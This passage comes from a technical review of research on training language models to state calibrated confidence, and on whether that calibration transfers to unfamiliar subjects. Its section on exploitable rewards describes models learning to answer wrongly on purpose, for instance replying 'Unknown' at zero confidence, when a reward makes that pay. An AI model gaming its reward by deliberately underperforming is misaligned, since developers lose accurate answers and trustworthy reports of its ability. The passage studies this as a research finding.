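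The ECE of 0.03 overstates how useful RLCR's confidence was. Its percentages were right on average but only moderately good at showing which answers were wrong. A model that got 62% of HotpotQA answers right and stated 62% confidence for every one would have an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of about 0.24, compared with RLCR's Brier score of 0.21.

RLCR also made responses longer, because the model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. HotpotQA responses averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for RLVR. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, responses shrank to 113 tokens and ECE rose only to 0.09. Asking the RLVR model for the same kind of analysis barely helped (its ECE was 0.34), so most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the prompt.

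A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems for training. On three mathematics tests, RLVR had an accuracy of 72.9% and an ECE of 0.26, while RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.10. The classifier matched RLCR's ECE and had a better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67.

One version of RLCR did lose a lot of accuracy. Before the reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples that combined its own solutions with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This warm-up gave the best calibration in the mathematics experiment, with an ECE of 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on five other datasets. But accuracy on those five datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 47.8% for the untrained model. Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned before.

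Calibrated confidence can also raise accuracy. Sampling several responses to a question from the RLCR model and weighting each one's vote by its stated confidence produced more accurate final answers than an ordinary majority vote.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage deliberate errors. They call the problem confidence reward hacking. In their notation, a right answer with confidence q earns f(q) and a wrong one earns g(q). A model has nothing to gain from answering wrongly, at any level of confidence, if and only if the reward meets three conditions:

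- f′(q) / (q − 1) = g′(q) / q for every q, which makes the true probability the best confidence to state.
- This ratio is never positive, so higher confidence never reduces the reward for a right answer or increases the reward for a wrong one.
- As confidence approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

For RLCR, f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² and g(q) = −q². The ratio is always −2, and both rewards are 0 at zero confidence, so RLCR only just meets the last condition. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty, a right answer at zero confidence gets −1 and a wrong one still gets 0. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence then has a higher expected reward than the model's best answer whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. If the reward is correctness plus the log score, that threshold is about 65%.

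Tan and colleagues also prove that rewards based on the abstention thresholds of Kalai and colleagues meet these conditions, as RLCR's reward does.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward. On a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some of the source texts, accuracy depended on the reward and the difficulty of the question:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
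| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, which predicts that a model benefits from answering wrongly only when its chance of success is low. A model trained with an exploitable reward might end up responding "Unknown" and stating 0% confidence.

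Exploitable rewards don't always cause such losses. The doubled penalty and the log score both reduced accuracy almost to zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but neither lowered it by more than about a point on ordinary HotpotQA questions. Tan and colleagues also found a simple repair for the log score: give it less than a fifth of its original weight and limit confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5%. With the lower weight, accuracy was close to that of the model trained only for correctness.

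### The case that the two goals conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training, even if the reward is highest for a model that is both accurate and calibrated. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. It is overconfident, because its average confidence is 90%. Training for accuracy makes the right responses more common, which raises average confidence. Training to lower average confidence makes the wrong responses more common, because they are the less confident ones.

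They prove that the two directions conflict whenever a model is overconfident and its right responses tend to be more confident than its wrong ones. However, they treat the model's accuracy as fixed when they calculate how to reduce calibration error. In the example, moving ten points of probability from wrong to right responses raises confidence from 90% to 91% but accuracy from 50% to 60%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 31, so training for accuracy also improves calibration. The proof identifies a possible source of conflict but doesn't show that improving accuracy must worsen calibration.

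The experimental evidence is also mixed. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLVR and with RLCR, and tested both models on five sets of competition and textbook problems. They tested the RLVR model twice, once using its token confidence and once asking it to state its confidence.

| Test | RLVR, token confidence | RLVR, stated confidence | RLCR, stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
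| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Average | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

On average, RLCR scored 3.9 points lower than the first set of RLVR results, but only 0.9 lower than the second. Asking the RLVR model for its confidence seems to have made its answers worse. In the like-for-like comparison, RLCR was more accurate on the three easier tests and less accurate on the two AIME competitions. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the 7-point loss on AIME 2024 is about two problems. The evidence for a loss is more consistent on code, where RLCR was less accurate on all three tests, averaging 48.2% against 51.4% for RLVR.

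Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer only for being right, and the tokens that state the confidence only for being close to a target. The target combines the result of that response with the success rate of all the sampled responses to the question. If two of eight responses are right and the two measures count equally, the target is 62.5% for a right response and 12.5% for a wrong one. Including the success rate makes the target less dependent on luck.

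In tests, DCPO kept the accuracy of RLVR and was better calibrated than RLCR. It averaged 60.8% accuracy on mathematics with an ECE of 0.128, against 0.139 for RLCR. On code, it averaged 51.5% with an ECE of 0.175, against 0.186 for RLCR. Removing the separation between the two rewards lowered accuracy on mathematics to 57.3% and doubled ECE to 0.258. This result is better evidence of interference than the proof, because it compares two versions of one method.

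However, DCPO's reward penalizes the absolute difference between the confidence and its target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a question and can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones. With equal weights, the target is about 85% for right responses and 35% for wrong ones. Always stating 85% gives the smallest average difference, although 70% would be calibrated. Ma and colleagues' proof that separate training gives calibrated confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

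### An independent comparison

Fan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B with all three methods, three times each, which gives an outside check on both RLCR and DCPO.

| Method | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Code accuracy | Code ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLVR | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |

RLCR was better calibrated than RLVR but lost 2.4 points of accuracy on mathematics and 2.8 on code. Each loss is a little less than twice its standard error, so neither is conclusive alone. The loss was clearer for models trained on code and tested on mathematics, where RLCR's accuracy was 51.5% and RLVR's was 56.4%. DCPO kept its accuracy in this test too, but its ECE on mathematics was no better than plain RLVR's.

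Fan and colleagues blame the way these methods express confidence. The model writes its confidence as a number, the training process scores it, and the score affects the model only through the reward. The models they trained with RLVR, RLCR and DCPO gave only a few different confidence values, so right and wrong answers often had the same confidence.

Their alternative, CREDO, reserves two special tokens for confidence, so the model doesn't have to write a number. If the model gives one token a probability of 6% and the other 2%, its confidence is 6/(6 + 2), or 75%. Because this value is computed from the model's probabilities, training can reduce its squared error directly, as in ordinary supervised learning. CREDO also gives more weight to responses with surprising results, such as confident wrong answers.

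In one training run on mathematics, CREDO reached an accuracy of 75.3% and an ECE of 0.094, both better than the averages for the other three methods. Without the extra weight for surprising results, its accuracy was 72.1%, about the same as DCPO's. Training the confidence directly therefore didn't seem to reduce accuracy, and using that confidence to guide the training of answers seemed to raise accuracy. These results come from the team that designed CREDO, so they need an outside check like the one Fan and colleagues gave RLCR and DCPO.

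### The confidence a model starts with

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found another obstacle to training. Before any reinforcement learning, three models from different developers stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence was high even for wrong answers.

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence numbers that the model actually writes. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but writes "95%" in 99 of 100 responses and "30%" in the other one. Writing "30%" would get a much higher reward, but it happens so rarely that training reinforces it only weakly. If the model wrote "30%" in one response in five, training would initially reinforce it about 16 times as strongly. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC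 did not improve. The model had shifted between a few frequently used numbers without getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Their solution, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence in each response with a target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target, so that low and middle values are no longer rare. The model learns the confidence from all the responses but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it isn't taught to reproduce mistakes.

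| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.73 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.82 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.86 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.78 |
| DCPO after CalibSFT | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.85 |

These are averages over eight mathematics tests. CalibSFT also improved accuracy, ECE and AUROC for the three other reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. On eight tests of general reasoning and factual knowledge, it raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across the five methods.

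The warm-up that Damani and colleagues used instead lowered accuracy outside mathematics. One possible reason is that another model wrote their uncertainty analyses, while CalibSFT trains the model on its own responses with only the confidence changed. The warm-up alone doesn't seem to explain CalibSFT's extra accuracy, because before reinforcement learning, the CalibSFT model was slightly less accurate on mathematics than the original.

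### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried to recover lost accuracy by changing the reward instead. Their model states two confidences, one in its answer (q) and one in the reasoning that led to it (r). RL-ARC starts with the RLCR reward and subtracts an extra penalty:

- a multiple of (q − r)² if the answer is right, which discourages high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning
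- a multiple of r² if the answer is wrong, which discourages confidence in the reasoning behind an error.

They trained three models on mathematics and found that RL-ARC recovered some of the accuracy RLCR had lost in each of them:

| Model | RLVR accuracy | RLCR accuracy | RL-ARC accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE | RL-ARC ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
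| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

On Llama, RL-ARC recovered 4.6 of the 7.4 points of accuracy that RLCR lost. On Qwen3-8B, RLCR had lowered accuracy only a little, and RL-ARC made almost no difference to it. When Lee and Lee tested each part of the penalty separately on unfamiliar kinds of question, the penalty on right answers mainly raised accuracy and the penalty on wrong answers mainly lowered ECE.

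With the added penalty, a model no longer gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. If both multiples are 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating about 48% confidence in its answer and 29% in its reasoning. Smaller multiples cause a smaller distortion. RL-ARC still had a lower ECE than RLCR, whose expected reward is highest when confidence is exactly calibrated. The push towards underconfidence may have helped because the trained models were still overconfident.

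### An optimum without a trade-off and training runs with one

Five teams have compared RLCR with RLVR on the same model and training questions. All results below are for the kind of task used in training. Ma and colleagues' mathematics figures are for stated confidence.

| Team | Model and task | RLVR accuracy | RLCR accuracy | Change in points | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
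| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% | 56.5% | −0.9 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 51.4% | 48.2% | −3.2 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | −2.4 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
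| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1% | 55.3% | −2.8 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | +1.2 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | −1.6 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

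RLCR reduced ECE in all eleven comparisons and accuracy in ten, with a median accuracy change of −1.6 points. The teams' interests may have affected these figures. Damani and colleagues designed RLCR and report small losses, while the other four teams used it as a baseline for their own methods and had less reason to tune it. Even so, a small loss of accuracy seems typical, though not inevitable, since accuracy rose in Wang and colleagues' run.

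This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the best possible model: one that always gives its most likely answer and states the true probability that it is correct. Training has a limited number of steps, relies on noisy samples, and changes the same parameters for both goals, so it can stop well short of that model.

Tan and colleagues provide direct evidence that training runs do stop before reaching the optimum. They compared several rewards that all meet their conditions. Except for plain correctness, each reward is maximized only by a calibrated model, but some penalize overconfidence more heavily and others underconfidence. If training had reached the optimum, all these rewards would have produced the same confidence. Instead, the models generally leaned towards the error that their reward penalized less.

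The size of the reward may also explain why a model can lose accuracy on hard questions in particular. With RLCR, the difference between what a right and a wrong answer earn is

[1 − (1 − q)²] − (−q²) = 2q.

The difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, whereas with RLVR it is always 1. Once a model has learned to state low confidence on hard questions, it therefore gets little extra reward for answering them correctly. The right answer still gets a higher reward, as the theorem requires, but the incentive to find it is weaker. That would fit the accuracy losses on the two AIME competitions, although standard GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, which may offset part of the effect.

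One of Tan and colleagues' other rewards has an even smaller difference at low confidence, about 0.11 at 10%. It meets all their conditions, so a model can't gain by answering wrongly. Yet on the easiest group of DeepMath-103K problems, the model trained with it was only 33% accurate, compared with 51% for the model trained with RLCR's reward and 53% for the one trained for correctness alone. On the other three datasets, its accuracy was within 2.5 points of that of the model trained for correctness alone. To protect accuracy, a reward therefore has to give the model enough reason to improve where it is still weak, as well as rule out deliberate errors.

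## Whether trained confidence carries over to unfamiliar questions

Developers can't grade a model's answers on every subject users will ask about, so training a model's confidence is of limited use unless the model stays calibrated on subjects the training left out.

There is good reason to doubt that trained confidence carries over to unfamiliar questions, because recognising an error usually takes some of the knowledge that would have prevented it. For example, a model might have learned that James Monroe was the third president. It answers "Monroe" every time, with the same probabilities as when it correctly names George Washington as the first. If developers grade its answers about presidents, training can make it less confident about them, but those grades contain no information about which of its answers on eye diseases are wrong. On this view, calibration training teaches a model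 how confident to sound on familiar material, and perhaps some general caution, but can't teach it to detect its own errors elsewhere.

### Accuracy and output consistency

The most direct evidence for the sceptical view comes from Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA (a large set of medical questions) and program-generated arithmetic problems. They held out whole topics from training, including philosophy, ophthalmology and multiplication by one-digit numbers, then tested the models' predictions on those topics.

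The models answered without reasoning first, so the experimenters could read off the probability of each option. For a single question, Yax and colleagues define accuracy as the probability the model gives to the right option. They compare it with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are on one option, right or wrong:

output consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where M is the number of options and H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the model's probabilities. With four options, of which A is right, some possible cases are:

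| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% on A, the rest split evenly | 95% | 0.82 |
| 95% on B, the rest split evenly | 1.7% | 0.82 |
| 50% on A, 50% on B | 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% on each option | 25% | 0 |

In the second case, the entropy is 0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 4.094 ≈ 0.253. Dividing by ln 4, or 1.386, gives 0.18, so output consistency is 0.82. This is the same as in the first case, even though the model is almost always right there and almost always wrong here. A confidence score based only on output consistency would therefore be the same in both cases.

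Yax and colleagues added an adapter and a probe to each model and trained them to minimize the squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy. The adapted network could no longer answer questions, so the original model answered them. The result was therefore a separate predictor, built from a copy of the model, rather than one model that both answers questions and judges its answers.

On the held-out topics, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. Part of the rise may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the untrained models wrote out a percentage and the trained ones gave a number through the probe. A high correlation also doesn't show that a model is calibrated, since a model that is 20 points overconfident on every question can have a perfect correlation.

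The more revealing result is what the trained confidence followed. These are the correlations for one training run of Qwen3.5-9B on held-out topics:

| Questions | Confidence and accuracy | Confidence and output consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The model was far too confident on many medical questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, although its accuracy on many questions was lower. We would expect this if confidence depended on output consistency. A model with no preference among four options has an accuracy of 25%, and only a preference for a wrong option can push accuracy lower.

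The other models generally followed the same pattern. On the academic and medical questions, the correlation with output consistency was higher by 0.12 on average. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27.

### Distance from the training questions

Arithmetic differed from the other subjects because its held-out topic was very similar to the training topics. The models had trained on multiplication by two-digit and three-digit numbers and on addition and subtraction at every difficulty level, so multiplication by one-digit numbers was hardly new. None of the training topics in MMLU-Pro is as similar to philosophy.

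Yax and colleagues checked this explanation by testing every trained model on all the datasets. After training on arithmetic, models' confidence followed their accuracy on arithmetic but followed output consistency on academic and medical questions. The confidence of models trained on academic or medical questions followed output consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic. Models could therefore judge their own accuracy on arithmetic only after training on similar problems.

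For a finer test, the team measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the training data, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The measure was the average distance to the 100 nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the more the confidence tended to resemble output consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between questions, and some of that probably reflects the large difference between arithmetic and everything else.

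Early in training, the models' confidence followed the consistency of their outputs on both training and held-out academic and medical questions. As training continued, confidence on the training questions came to follow accuracy almost perfectly, but confidence on the held-out topics still followed output consistency. The models seem to have first learned a general rule that ties confidence to consistency, then memorised how well they did on particular questions.

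Yax and colleagues compare the general rule to first-person knowledge, because the model uses something about its own state. They compare the memorised results to third-person knowledge, which an outside observer could gain by watching the model answer. They argue that a model has no direct access to the truth and may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so it may be unable to detect, from its own state, errors it makes consistently.

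The probe may simply have read the answer probabilities, because it was attached at the end of the network, where the model computes them. When the team retrained everything with the probe in the middle, confidence still followed output consistency on academic and medical questions, so reading those probabilities can't be the whole explanation. But the close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared, and the average correlation with accuracy on held-out topics fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

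These findings have limited scope because the models were small, compressed to save memory, and given no chance to reason. They also predicted their accuracy before answering, so they could not check a finished answer for contradictions or failed calculations. Their confidence followed output consistency on these questions, but confidence may behave differently when a reasoning model judges its own solution.

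### Rankings carry over better than percentages

Even on the medical questions, the correlation with accuracy is high, at 0.81. When a model knows a subject fairly well, most of its consistent answers are correct, so output consistency is a useful guide there. Consistency is also available for any question, which is why it generalizes.

However, it doesn't supply the right percentage. Suppose a model puts 95% probability on one option for many questions. In a familiar subject, that option is right 80% of the time, so the average accuracy on these questions is about 76%, and training teaches the model to state 76%. In an unfamiliar subject, the option is right only half the time, and the average accuracy is about 48%. If the model still states 76%, it is 28 points overconfident. Its confidence can still be higher on these questions than on ones where it spreads its probability across several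 options, which it gets right even less often. AUROC would then stay well above chance while ECE rose.

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. For each question, they sampled several answers, counted how many agreed with the most common one, and looked up how often answers with that much agreement were right. They then trained the model to give its most common answer and state that percentage as its confidence.

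On new questions from the three training datasets, GPT-4.1-mini's average ECE fell from 0.59 to 0.06. On three unfamiliar datasets, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.19:

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

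AUROC improved on all three unfamiliar datasets, though by much less than on the training datasets, while ECE got worse on TruthfulQA. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so these differences come from changes in its confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to state the raw agreement between their answers, without using graded answers to convert it to a percentage. On the training datasets, AUROC was about the same as with the conversion, but ECE was 0.27 higher on average. Agreement alone was therefore enough to rank answers by how likely they were to be right, but graded answers were needed to calibrate the percentages. The conversion reflects how often consistent answers are right in the training subjects, so it can easily be wrong for other subjects.

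Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, observed the same split in a model that judges other models' answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on eight models' graded answers to MMLU questions. They then tested it on answers from a model outside those eight, and on answers to TriviaQA, a question set it had not trained on.

| Test | Judge | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
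| New model (Phi-3-mini) | General judge | 0.017 | 0.88 |
| New model (Phi-3-mini) | Judge trained on Phi-3-mini | 0.026 | 0.85 |
| New dataset (TriviaQA) | General judge | 0.105 | 0.90 |
| New dataset (TriviaQA) | Judge trained on TriviaQA | 0.023 | 0.90 |
| New dataset (TriviaQA) | General judge, recalibrated | 0.031 | 0.90 |

The general judge did better on a new model than a judge trained for that model. On the new dataset, it ranked answers as well as a judge trained on that dataset, but its ECE was more than four times as high. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data removed most of the difference, so a developer can correct the percentages by grading a few hundred answers in the new subject. A general assistant is harder to recalibrate, because nobody knows in advance which correction a user's question needs. For one small model, for example, the best temperature varied greatly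 between two datasets.

When Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to judge finished answers, Qwen judged both its own and Llama's answers better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. The result supports the sceptics' premise that detecting errors takes knowledge, but it also suggests that a more knowledgeable model could judge the answers of a less knowledgeable one.

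They found no sign, however, that models know their own abilities better than other models do. When the judges saw only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate, and the comparison is weak evidence for or against self-knowledge.

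### From mathematics to science and trivia

Confidence trained with reinforcement learning also carries over in part. For example, RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on its training task but 0.21 on six other datasets. In a harder test, *CALIBER* trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters only on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then evaluated them on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and on the factual questions of TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

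In the paper's own method, the model states its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it states how likely it is to solve the problem, and training compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it states how likely that answer is to be right, and training compares this estimate with whether the answer was correct. The accuracy, AUROC and Brier skill scores below are for the second estimate. The skill scores are calculated from the published accuracies and Brier scores.

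| Test | Size | Accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE | CALIBER ECE | AUROC | Brier skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | 7B | 38.2% | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| GPQA | 30B | 58.0% | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 63.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 57.0% | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5.0% | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.67 | −2.4 |
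| SimpleQA | 30B | 4.9% | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.67 | −3.6 |

Training on mathematics made confidence more accurate on trivia and science, since CALIBER's ECE was much lower than RLVR's on every test. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest sceptical view, that nothing carries over. But the benefit varied. On TriviaQA, confidence was informative and reasonably well calibrated. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE was low mostly because its average confidence was about right. Its skill score was −0.04, so it would have done slightly better by always stating 38%.

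On SimpleQA, both models answered only one question in twenty correctly and were still far too confident. The small model that Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics was also overconfident on it. These models can rank their answers by likely correctness somewhat better than chance, but their confidence seems to barely reflect how rarely they answer such questions correctly.

Training on mathematics can also harm accuracy on other subjects. The 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLCR scored less than a point below the one trained with RLVR on the mathematics test, but 17 points below it on GPQA (42.8% against 59.9%).

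Good calibration on familiar questions doesn't reliably predict which training method will stay calibrated on unfamiliar ones. *CALIBER* swapped its two training targets, so that confidence before reasoning had to match the result of one attempt and confidence after answering had to match the average success rate. For the smaller model, the swap changed ECE only slightly on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but raised it from 0.30 to 0.53 on SimpleQA and also raised it on the other two unfamiliar tests.

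Different teams also disagree about which methods work on unfamiliar questions. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that separate predictors often lost their advantage on code and factual questions, while its own method, CoCA, in which the model states its confidence before answering, generally stayed well calibrated. But when the *CALIBER* team used a simplified version of CoCA to train two models on mathematics, the smaller model had an ECE of 0.39 on GPQA and the larger one had an AUROC of 0.50 on TriviaQA, no better than chance. The simplification may be partly to blame, but these results are a reason to wait for independent tests before trusting the results reported for a new method on unfamiliar questions.

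### Which tasks a model will fail

A model might avoid many errors just by identifying the kinds of task it does badly. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) tested this with three models that answer questions about images. Kim and Moon trained the models to predict their own accuracy on various kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, and then asked for predictions on kinds that were not in the training data.

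Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy on these unseen kinds of question by 13 to 16 points on average. Afterwards, their average prediction was within about 2 points. But when asked which of two unseen kinds they would do better on, the trained models were right only 48% to 68% of the time. Choosing the kind on which other models had the higher average accuracy was right 94% to 96% of the time, because the same tasks tend to be hard for all models. Training therefore corrected the models' overall confidence without teaching them on which kinds of question to be more or less confident.

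Kim and Moon gave 26 open models five questions of each kind, without telling them whether their answers were right, and averaged the probabilities each model gave to its own answers. For 23 of the models, these averages gave some indication of the tasks on which that model was weaker or stronger than others. The predictions that models made before answering were much less informative about this. Like output consistency, the averages come from the model's own probabilities and need no graded answers.

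The distinction between a hard task and a failed attempt also matters for agents, which act in many steps. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state, at every step, the probability that it would eventually succeed. The model was trained separately for household chores described in text, text adventures and online shopping. On recordings of new tasks, AUROC rose from near chance to 0.68 for chores, 0.72 for text adventures and 0.85 for shopping.

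Step number and the length of the model's output partly explain this. A formula that used only these two factors had an AUROC of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 on the same tasks, presumably because failing attempts run longer. After Hathidara removed the influence of both factors, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so the model had learned something else as well. In a further experiment with live household tasks, the agent's confidence at the first step already predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but was worse at distinguishing successful from failing attempts at the same task. This fits the sceptical view fairly well, because learning which tasks are hard doesn't require the agent to detect its own mistakes.

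Long answers pose a related problem, since one answer can contain both familiar and unfamiliar claims. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence it writes, treating the sentence and its score as a single action. The paper argues that this lets the model revise a doubtful sentence as well as lower its score. This argument is about how to train the scores, and doesn't give a reason to expect them to stay reliable on new subjects.

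### Broader training

If trained confidence works best near the training data, training on more varied data is an obvious remedy. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested this with a separate predictor that uses up to 48 measurements of an agent's run to estimate whether the run succeeded. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants, predictors trained on a single other domain had an ECE of about 0.26, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 for predictors trained on GAIA itself. A predictor trained on a diverse mix of other domains did better than either.

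Training the predictor on GAIA itself, rather than on a single other domain, improved its percentages but not its ranking. With the same 48 measurements, predictors trained either way had an AUROC of 0.62.

Training on more than one kind of task can also help. Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on these comparisons alone didn't improve the confidence percentages that models stated for single questions, and training on percentages didn't reliably improve the comparisons. When GPT-4.1-mini trained on both, its ECE on the unfamiliar medical and legal questions fell to 0.15, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 after training on percentages alone. Its AUROC rose on all three unfamiliar datasets. But its ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.13, still worse than the 0.10 before either kind of training.

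More varied data may work because it leaves fewer questions unfamiliar, rather than because the model learns a general way to detect errors. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that signals of confidence inside models carried over between similar datasets, but not consistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Whether the model has learned a general method may matter little to a developer whose training covers most of what users ask, but it matters a great deal for rare subjects, where a model is most likely to hold a false belief that no grader has checked.

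### Whether larger models transfer better

Trained confidence might carry over better in larger models because they know more about subjects outside the calibration training. Some older results suggest this. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar kinds of question, larger models were better at giving higher confidence to the questions they could answer. Dan and Roth found that larger models also tended to be better calibrated on unfamiliar data, though perhaps only because they were more accurate.

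In *CALIBER*, the larger of the two models had a lower ECE on GPQA, where it was also far more accurate, but a higher ECE on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The gap on SimpleQA was clear even though the two models had nearly equal accuracy there. The larger model's AUROC was higher on GPQA and TriviaQA and about the same on SimpleQA. The models also have different architectures, so none of these differences can be confidently attributed to size.

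A clearer experiment would give several sizes of one model family the same calibration training, then test them on subjects increasingly different from those used in training. But ECE and AUROC alone would not show whether larger models had learned to detect their own errors, because the consistency of their outputs might predict accuracy better than it does in smaller models.

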